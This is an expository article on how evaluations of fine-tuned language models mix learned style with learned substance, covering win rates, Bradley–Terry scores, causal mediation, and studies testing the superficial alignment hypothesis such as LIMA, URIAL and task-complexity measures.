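# Separating learned style from learned substance in evaluations of fine-tuned language models

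## What counts as style, what counts as substance, and how ratings mix them

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. This first phase is called pre-training. Fine-tuning, which some papers call post-training, is any training that comes after it. Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant, and people who compare the two usually prefer the assistant by a wide margin. Fine-tuned models write differently from base models in length, layout and tone, and they may also solve more problems or make fewer false statements. A rating gives one number for the whole answer, so it is hard to tell how much each of these differences contributes to the preference.

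### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on fine-tuning, shows two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly supplies the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B replies in two sentences, giving the same name and the dates of Bush's two terms. The base model's response does not show whether it could have supplied the dates too. The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that it could have, because it holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training, while fine-tuning teaches format and style.

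Fine-tuning usually starts with example answers. The model trains on questions paired with good replies, with the same next-word objective as before, and learns to answer where it used to continue. Preference training follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model called InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for example answers and 33,000 for comparisons, in which hired labellers ranked several outputs. From the rankings they trained a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. For a prompt x, the standard training loss is

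loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point:

maximise: average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

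A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward comes from a verifier instead of a rater's taste. Lambert associates training on example answers mainly with format, preference training mainly with style, and training with checkable rewards with gains on the tasks that have them.

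If labellers like bold headings, preference training teaches the reward model to score them highly and the language model to produce them. A later evaluation by similar raters then partly measures how well the language model has learned those raters' tastes.

### Win rates and strength scores

Open-ended answers have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice questions, so evaluators ask people or another language model, known as a judge model, to rate them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a judge model: it can pick the better of two answers, grade one answer alone, or grade with a reference solution. The prompt for comparing two answers lists accuracy alongside depth, creativity and level of detail, and includes an instruction to ignore length, but it gives no weights. A judge can therefore follow the prompt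 and still choose a detailed answer with an error over a brief answer with no errors.

The simplest summary of such verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats the answer of a fixed baseline. For a model m and a baseline b,

win rate(m, b) = 100 × average over prompts of P(rater prefers m's answer to b's).

A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of w% into (100 − w)%. In the InstructGPT study, labellers preferred the largest fine-tuned model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. These examples didn't change GPT-3's weights, so some of the original gap came from how GPT-3 interpreted the task. Ouyang and colleagues also measured truthfulness separately and found an improvement that the preference figures alone could not have established.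 On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Win rates become misleading when models face different opponents, because a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over a strong one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives this as the reason why arenas, public sites where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote, use the Bradley–Terry model instead. (The best known arena is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena.) The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i one strength score sᵢ and assumes that

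P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Fitting it means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The reward-model loss above is the same formula applied to single answers. Leaderboards usually stretch the scale so that a 400-point gap means tenfold odds of winning, which makes the expected win rate 64% for a 100-point gap. The formula does not include the reasons for votes.

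### A test for telling them apart

Here, style means the properties of an answer that an editor could change without changing its claims, reasoning or stated certainty. Replacing "utilise" with "use" is a change of style, and so is removing bold type. Substance is what the answer asserts and how well it does the task, including its correctness, completeness and reasoning, and whether the evidence warrants its confidence.

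Under this test, extra length changes an answer's substance if it adds facts, for better or worse depending on whether they are true and relevant, but changes only its style if it repeats what the answer already says. Zheng and colleagues deliberately created such repetition by having GPT-4 rephrase the items in an answer's numbered list without adding information, then placing the rephrased items before the originals. In their molecular biology example, transcription and translation each appear twice. GPT-3.5 judged the padded version more detailed and more accurate, while GPT-4 marked it down for redundancy. A word count can't distinguish repetition from added facts. A preference for length is an error only where the extra length adds nothing, so the judge models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) were right to prefer the longer answer when it was complete and the other had been cut short,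 as they did 88–100% of the time.

Real answers rarely grow in just one of these ways. Lambert prints two replies to a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one from a model trained on example answers and one from the same model after preference training, and describes their information as similar. The second is much longer and has far more structure. It also mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which the first does not, and leaves out prosthetics, which the first lists as an application. Most of the difference is style, but these changes in topic are substance.

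A numbered list in a set of instructions is usually style, because the numbers add no claim if the prose version already shows the order with words like "first" and "then". But if the numbers are the only sign that the steps must come in that order, deleting them removes information. Numbered steps may also be easier to follow reliably, which is a real benefit to readers. Style can therefore be valuable, and Lambert argues that it makes up much of what users value in these models.

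A written-out chain of reasoning is part of an answer's substance. Cutting it might not change the conclusion, but readers could no longer check that conclusion or tell whether a correct one came from good or bad reasoning. The layout of the reasoning, such as one equation per line or a paragraph, can count as style.

The word "probably" is substance, because "this will probably work" and "this will work" are different claims and at most one of them fits the evidence. Studies of style often measure or change substance as well. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) generates several abstracts from the same research content and has a judge model decide which makes "stronger or more sensationalized claims". This criterion combines sensational wording, which may be style, with the strength of the claims, which is substance. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style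 Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the experimenters cut training answers to a target length and found that this also removed hedges, clarifying questions and enumerations, so they declined to describe the change as surface-only.

The test needs one exception, for formats the user requested. One exam question in the judging study ends with "Output the answer only", and one writing task requires every sentence to start with the letter A. An editor could break either rule without changing any claim, but the answer would then fail the task. Requested form therefore counts as substance, so a bulleted list is style unless the prompt asked for one.

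Experimenters who want to separate style from substance cleanly have to build that separation into the experiment. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assembled answers from a bank of true and false statements. Each answer had the same number of statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added an elaboration clause with no content to some answers, independently of quality. This design still has a weakness, because the clauses were meant to sound authoritative and a reader could take that as a sign of greater certainty.

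Asking a model to change its style gives even weaker control. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that prompting for one feature, such as concision, also changes features the prompt didn't ask for, including how expert the answer seems. The test applies to finished answers, and an answer produced by the instruction "write more briefly" may still fail it.

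### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain and what that means for cooking pasta. The first answer reads, in full: "Yes, because the air pressure is lower. Pasta takes longer to cook." The second opens with a friendly sentence and a heading, bolds "lower air pressure", and correctly explains why the boiling point falls. It then wrongly concludes that pasta cooks faster because the water boils sooner, and suggests draining it two minutes early.

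Most people would say the second answer is better in style, but it is worse in substance because its practical advice is backwards. Raters who know the physics or check the conclusion pick the first answer, while those who skim see a correct explanation, a clear layout and a useful-looking tip, and pick the second. If 30% of raters notice the error and the rest go by presentation, the second answer wins 70% of its comparisons. A model that always wrote this way would then stand about 147 points above an opponent that always wrote tersely and correctly, on the usual Bradley–Terry scale. If the only change were that 80% of raters noticed the error, the model would stand about 241 points below its opponent.

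In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang draw the same contrast between a terse, accurate model and a flowery, weaker one, and conclude that "which is better" has no one-dimensional answer. A single strength score still ranks such models on one dimension.

### Two paths from fine-tuning to the rating

A small causal diagram makes the problem precise. An arrow means "affects".

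fine-tuning → style → rating

fine-tuning → substance → rating

A mediator is a variable that lies on a path from cause to effect. Style is a mediator because fine-tuning changes it, and it in turn changes the rating. Raters respond to stylistic features such as headings, so the path through style is as causal as the path through substance. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the effect through style "spurious", but that label depends on a view about what ratings ought to measure.

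A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Task difficulty is an example. Hard questions tend to draw longer and worse answers, so in a mixed set of questions, long answers may get poor ratings even though their length did no harm. Difficulty can also distort a comparison of models if one model receives harder questions. Fine-tuning does not cause difficulty, and an evaluator can remove its effect from the comparison by giving both models the same prompts.

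Ignoring a confounder biases the estimate of the effect under study, so an analyst should balance it or adjust for it. A mediator creates no such bias, and adjusting for it changes which effect is estimated. *How much control do we really need?* (2024) explains in general terms that this adjustment is a mistake for someone who wants the total effect, but appropriate for someone who wants the controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed.

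Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning adds 0.8 to a model's Bradley–Terry score (before any rescaling) through style and 0.3 through substance. With the total gain of 1.1, the fine-tuned model beats its base model 75% of the time. With style held equal, the gain is 0.3 and the win rate is 57%. A company deciding which model its users will like needs the 75% figure, while a researcher asking whether the model's answers became more accurate or more complete needs something closer to the 57% figure.

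Papers differ on whether to call style a mediator or a confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as an "undesirable mediator" between the model and the judge's verdict, and treats the difficulty of the instruction as a separate variable that the model does not cause. Li and colleagues call length and markdown confounders when they introduce style control, an adjustment of arena scores for measured style. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between models, also puts length, headings and bold text under "confounder analysis". The regressions are closely related, but the labels suggest different readings of the adjusted score. Style is a mediator, so the adjusted score answers a narrower question, and the unadjusted score is still a correct answer to the broader one. If style were a confounder, the adjusted score would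 simply be the corrected version of the unadjusted score.

Holding style fixed also isolates substance only if the measured style features contain no substance, and length does not meet that condition. Li and colleagues concede that writing out a chain of reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. Such reasoning, like difficulty, affects both length and rating, but it comes from the model itself, so giving both models the same questions does not remove its effect. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government's arena Compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) make the same point about completeness: adjusting for length can remove a useful signal of quality along with the bias. In the invented example, suppose that 0.3 of the 0.8 credited to style came from longer answers that contained more correct facts. The true contribution of substance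 is then 0.6, or a win rate of 65%, but an adjustment that removed the whole 0.8 would still report 57%.

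## Does fine-tuning mostly change style?

In the last example, most of the gain from fine-tuning came from style, but the numbers were invented. The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that the same is largely true of real fine-tuning. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hypothesis. It holds that alignment, the paper's word for fine-tuning, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pre-training text comes in many formats, such as forum threads, exam papers and advertisements. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to pick the format of a helpful assistant's reply.

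The hypothesis bundles together claims that can come apart:

- Models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pre-training.
- A rather small set of examples is enough to adapt a model, which Zhou and colleagues derive as a corollary.
- What the model learns from those examples is format.

Success with a small set doesn't establish the claim about format, because a few examples might also teach a method of solving problems. Needing many examples wouldn't refute the claim about pre-training either, since a base model could have an ability that is hard to bring out.

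The evidence from 2023 and 2024 comes from models that were fine-tuned using example answers and human preferences, and that developers have long since replaced. It still matters because much of the later debate is about how to interpret it.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference training. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters.

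Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts, and could call a tie. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a smaller LLaMA model, Zhou and colleagues increased the training data up to 16-fold, but ChatGPT's helpfulness grades for the answers stayed about the same.

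By the standards of 2023, this was good evidence that a small, careful dataset could produce a likeable assistant, but much weaker evidence about capabilities. Zhou and colleagues published preference comparisons and hand-graded answers, but no scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. Raters might have liked LIMA because it could do what the larger products did or because it wrote like them. The flat helpfulness grades are similarly ambiguous, because a model's accuracy can rise without raising the grade it gets from a judge model.

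### Comparing models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Lin and colleagues used these probabilities to find the places where a fine-tuned model departs from its base model:

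1. They gave a question to the fine-tuned model and recorded its answer, taking the most probable token each time.
2. At every position in that answer, they gave the base model the question plus everything the fine-tuned model had written up to that point.
3. They looked up where the fine-tuned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking.

A position is "unshifted" if the base model also ranks the token first, "marginal" if it ranks the token second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks the token lower.

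Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The shifted tokens were often words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember" and "sorry", which open a reply, organise it or introduce a warning. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base and fine-tuned models both ranked the correct answer, "Chihuahua", first. Shifts were most common near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant.

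The count has three weaknesses as a measure of style. The base model receives the fine-tuned model's preceding words at every step, so agreement shows that it can continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one. The count also weights all tokens equally, but in the pasta example, changing the single token "slower" to "faster" would reverse the advice. Finally, some of the supposedly stylistic tokens carry substance. "Cannot" and "sorry" often begin a refusal, and turning an answer into a refusal changes what it asserts.

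*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) tested directly whether a small number of shifts can matter. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version's probabilities were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions. The team then let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, but took the next token from this fine-tuned model wherever the two diverged by more than a set amount. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the fine-tuned model. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the fine-tuned model's solutions lowered its accuracy back to 8%. With a version trained using a different recipe, replacing 7.8% of the tokens raised the base model's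 accuracy from 8% to 44%.

The base model's choices were mostly plausible in context, and some of the swapped tokens would seem interchangeable to a reader. Even at the positions where the models diverged most, the fine-tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues' cut-offs would classify these top-three positions as unshifted or marginal, so their method would miss many of the changes behind a threefold gain in accuracy.

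The fine-tuned model mostly chose among continuations that were already likely under the base model, which supports the idea that the underlying ability came from pre-training. But the difference between solving 8% and 25% of the problems is a difference of substance, which counts against the claim that fine-tuning mostly changes style. The kinds of words that shift don't establish whether style or substance has changed. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), the words that shifted after reinforcement learning on mathematics include "But" and "So". In a solution, "But" may mark the point where the model abandons a wrong approach, even though it looks like a matter of phrasing on a list.

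The Qwen team found that training on example answers changes the probabilities at many more token positions than reinforcement learning does. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' categories to reasoning tasks, reports the same contrast. The difference probably arises because a model trained to copy someone else's text must also adopt its wording, whether or not the wording helps. A larger number of shifted tokens therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more.

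### A prompt in place of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a base model act as an assistant without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts the same text before every question, describing the assistant's role and giving three sample questions with answers. The sample answers first engage with the question, then list numbered points where suitable, and end with a summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

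GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and depth. With the URIAL prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with the prompt also scored higher than its fine-tuned version, 4.74 to 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B, with the same prompt, scored 4.33, below its fine-tuned version's 4.47.

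The prompt did not change the models' weights, so the facts in these answers must have come from pre-training. This is the study's best support for the hypothesis. The scores are harder to interpret. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a few sample answers in a plain style, GPT-4 rated the factuality of its output at 3.56. With the URIAL prompt, the rating rose to 4.16, and the average answer grew from 87 words to 200. The model may have made fewer mistakes when it wrote fuller answers, or GPT-4 may have given higher ratings to answers that were better presented.

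The result did not hold up well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on more base models, using the two-turn questions of MT-Bench. On the first turn, every prompted base model did worse than its official fine-tuned version except Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which were both in the original study. On the second turn, the prompted models did significantly worse, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. Lin and colleagues had themselves warned that mathematics, coding and agent tasks might still require fine-tuning.

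They also reported a case in which fine-tuning had made the substance of an answer worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, the base model Mistral-7B, with the URIAL prompt, correctly gave the new name, Meta. The fine-tuned version answered that the name had not changed. The base model evidently contained the fact, and fine-tuning had made it harder to elicit. Evidence that knowledge comes from pre-training therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning has no effect on the accuracy of answers.

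### Accuracy that keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied the capability tests that LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the data allowed. They then measured performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. In each case performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

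P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. There was no point at which the models had learned the format and stopped improving.

A power law also means diminishing returns. If b is 5, ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by about 1.6, and 100 examples give 40% of the accuracy that 10,000 would. Someone who expects a small dataset to exhaust the possible gains will see this as a refutation, but someone who expects it to give a useful model may not. Zhou and colleagues wrote only that a small set could "sufficiently tune" a model, while Raghavendra and colleagues tested the stronger claim that it saturates performance.

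Their analysis of mistakes bears more directly on style. They had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers from base Llama 3 models and from versions fine-tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew. So the models learned the format quickly, as the hypothesis predicts, but they also kept getting better at reasoning and arithmetic, which mattered more for getting answers right.

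The same study has one of the clearest examples of a judge preferring the less accurate model. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The LIMA-trained copy answered 14.7% of GSM8K's test questions correctly, and the GSM8K-trained copy answered 46.5% correctly. GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained copy's 0.24% of the time.

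These figures imply that the judge preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16.2% of the questions. The mathematics-trained copy must have been right, and the LIMA-trained copy wrong, on at least 31.8% (46.5 minus 14.7). The judge did not prefer the LIMA-trained copy on 15.6% of the questions, and even if all of those fell within the 31.8%, 16.2% would remain. On the multi-step questions, however, the more accurate copy also won more comparisons, by 57% to 20%.

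This also helps explain why Zhou and colleagues saw no benefit from more data. They had ChatGPT grade helpfulness, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues measured accuracy. The training data also differed, and extra Stack Exchange answers would not teach arithmetic as directly as worked arithmetic problems do. Both findings can be correct, because adding general examples may stop improving a general impression of helpfulness while adding examples of a particular task keeps improving performance on it.

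Raghavendra and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could add knowledge. They wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each of 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on the multi-step questions from 12% to 37%. It raised the accuracy of a copy that had first been fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning, with no new facts, from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model facts and make it better at using them. This refutes the claim that models learn everything in pre-training, but 100 news events are a tiny addition to a pre-training collection, so the result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that learning happens "almost entirely" in pre-training.

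### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of fine-tuning is superficial. A language model passes its input through many layers, which combine information from different parts of the text into a list of numbers for each position. A final output layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. In symbols, if f(x) is the result of the earlier layers for the text x, and W is the output layer's table of weights, then

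token scores = W · f(x).

Chen and colleagues froze f and trained only a correction to W, to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the fine-tuned model's. They counted whatever this correction could reproduce as superficial, because the correction affects the choice of tokens without changing the layers that relate one part of the text to another. The table gives their results for Llama 2 on GSM8K (mathematics), TruthfulQA (factual answers) and AdvBench (harmful requests).

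| Llama 2 model | GSM8K, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | AdvBench, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B base with corrected output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B fine-tuned | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B base with corrected output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B fine-tuned | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The correction reproduced all of the safety gain, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of the gain in mathematics. Chen and colleagues attribute the remainder to reasoning and the use of context. Their example is a question about the total price of some pastries. The base model added up three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer had bought. With the corrected output layer, the model laid out the steps and calculated the three costs correctly ($204, $160 and $330), but gave their sum as $894. The fine-tuned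 model laid out similar steps and reached the correct total, $694.

The example also shows that "superficial" in this sense doesn't mean "stylistic". The corrected model worked out three products that the base model had not attempted, and the 7B model's accuracy across GSM8K almost quadrupled. Each token that the output layer selects becomes part of the text that the frozen layers process next. Once the answer begins "To find the total cost", those layers are continuing a worked solution, which changes what they compute. A change that only affects the choice of tokens can therefore alter the reasoning and the conclusion. The output layer alone can also make the model refuse a harmful request, which changes what the answer does for the user.

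The layer where a change occurs is a poor guide to what kind of change it is. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the final layers are the most sensitive to training on example answers, while the middle layers stay stable. Yet training only the middle layers beat a standard form of lightweight fine-tuning by up to 10.2% on GSM8K. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a change in how two models turn what they represent into an answer, and traced it to the early layers.

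### The shortest program that reaches a score

By 2025, researchers had several measures of superficiality, based on whether adapting a model took only a few examples, a few shifted tokens, a short prompt, or a change to one layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) replaced these with a single quantity, the amount of information needed to adapt the model.

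They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are problems in words, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

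C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

Task complexity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Task complexity extends this to a range of inputs and allows for imperfect performance, since a program that is right 90% of the time may be far shorter than one that is always right.

A program that solves 90% of grade-school problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand ordinary language and plan a solution. The conditional version of the measure gives the program free access to the weights θ of a trained model:

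C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many tasks of practical interest, the first quantity is large and the second is small, because pre-training has already supplied most of the information needed and only a short program is missing.

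No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat a Python script, together with any data it loads, as the program, and don't count standard software libraries. They build short programs in three ways, which match the older arguments for the hypothesis:

- **Data.** The program contains a compressed set of training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. This corresponds to LIMA's argument from few examples.
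- **Parameters.** The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone has trained in advance, and attaches it to the model.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each question, as URIAL does.

The compression uses the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and an unlikely one takes many. A worked example made up of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability therefore takes very little space, even if it runs to hundreds of words. Only the size of the finished program counts, not the work of training the adapter or choosing the examples.

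Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many such programs for three open models and plotted each program's length against its score. Programs that used prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, those that used training data at middle lengths, and those that used adapters at the longest. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The scripts that run the prompts take up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, as its length suggests, its examples took up only about 650 bits.

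Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a different method and found an even smaller update. They brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning. Training on example answers required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The 26 bytes don't include the code that applies the update, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a program length.

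### What fine-tuning does to the program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same measure to fine-tuning itself by repeating the search on two models before and after their developers had fine-tuned them. Before fine-tuning, Olmo3-7B could reach 67.6% on GSM8K, but only with a program 5 million bits long (about 625 kilobytes). Its best score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, took a program of about 3 megabytes. For the smaller SmolLM3, the gains on GSM8K levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. After fine-tuning, high scores took less than a kilobyte, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved them further.

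On this account, pre-training makes good performance possible and fine-tuning makes it easy to reach. But the scores also rose. The highest score any program achieved on GSM8K was 58.4% with the pre-trained SmolLM3 and 82.8% with the fine-tuned version. The hypothesis in its original form does not obviously explain a gain of 24 points over the best result the search found with the pre-trained model.

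Both findings call for caution. The lengths are upper bounds, so a short program proves that little information is enough, but failing to find one doesn't prove that more is needed. The pre-trained models might reach their best scores with far shorter programs than the search found, which would make the effect of fine-tuning look smaller. The search relied on training on examples, and Morris and colleagues found much smaller updates with reinforcement learning than with that method, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The fine-tuning data for both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "pre-training" for the first stage of training only, but the developers of SmolLM3 trained it on a further 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and fine-tuning, so some of the difference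 may come from this intermediate stage.

### The replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that their definition answers the earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. The new definition allows for this because each claim specifies a target score. A model may need very little information to reach 70% on a task and a great deal to reach 90%. The results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues follow this pattern, with a 151-kilobyte program taking Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K and much longer programs barely improving on that score.

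This is a fair answer to the argument from saturation, and it stays close to what Zhou and colleagues first wrote, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The definition requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for either because they consider any choice arbitrary. Without thresholds, the result is a curve of program length against score, which is informative but can't be true or false. They also assume that the tasks are complex, without estimating how long a program would have to be if it didn't use a trained model.

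They reply to Chen and colleagues that the output layer is the wrong place to look. On GSM8K, training only that layer of Olmo3-7B gave long, inaccurate programs, and other methods gave shorter and more accurate ones. The part of the gain that the output layer misses might therefore need very little information, if that information can go elsewhere in the model. They see no reason to reserve the word "superficial" for what a single linear layer can learn. The two groups' results don't conflict, because one measures where a change is located and the other measures how large it is.

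### What "superficial" can mean

A change can be superficial because it takes few examples, touches few tokens, sits near the output or fits into a short program, but none of these implies that it affects only style. The instruction "Reverse every yes-or-no answer" is 30 characters long, or 240 bits uncompressed. A model that followed it would keep its tone, layout and length, but every yes-or-no answer would switch from true to false or from false to true. Conversely, a model might need thousands of pages to learn to write like a particular novelist, without its claims necessarily becoming more accurate.

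The experiments contain cases of the first kind. When 4,358 bits raise a model's accuracy from below 30% to 72%, a large share of its answers go from wrong to right, which is a change of substance by the editor's test. Zhou and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when they found that training on answers that acknowledged the question before answering it generally improved the model's performance. They suggested that the format might help the model form a chain of thought, in which case it would affect more than style.

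Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the ability was in the base model all along and the short program only brought it out, and the evidence largely supports them. But raters see only the answers. If a fine-tuned model solves a problem that its base model could have solved but didn't, its answer is better in substance, wherever the ability came from. The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, not why raters prefer an answer, so it doesn't justify assuming that most of a fine-tuned model's lead in a comparison comes from style. Assuming that most of the lead comes from substance isn't justified either, because GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model on 84% of mathematics questions, though that model could solve only 15% of them.

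## How style affects human raters

GPT-4o judged the answers to the mathematics questions, but preference training and arenas also rely on human judgements, and people might make the same mistake. We can't tell from arena votes whether they do, because answers with more formatting tend to win, but the models that write them may also be more accurate. Experiments can separate the effects of style and correctness by varying each independently.

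Style could raise a person's rating of an answer in three ways:

- People may like the style for itself. A friendly reply can be pleasanter to read even for someone who knows exactly how accurate it is.
- They may treat style as a cue to quality. Someone who can't easily check an answer may assume that a detailed or fluent one is more reliable.
- Style may hide errors. A reader who would catch a mistake in a hesitant answer may pass over it in a confident one.

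If raters like an answer's style, they should be more satisfied with the answer, but their beliefs about its accuracy shouldn't change. If they treat style as a cue to accuracy, it should make correct and incorrect answers more believable by the same amount. If style hides errors, that effect can only occur in answers that contain errors.

### Fluent errors against short or clumsy answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) created answers with known flaws. They chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that ordinary readers could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question: one correct, three with factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major), and two imitating an English learner who makes spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and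 50 words. Wu and Aji then reviewed all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaws. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

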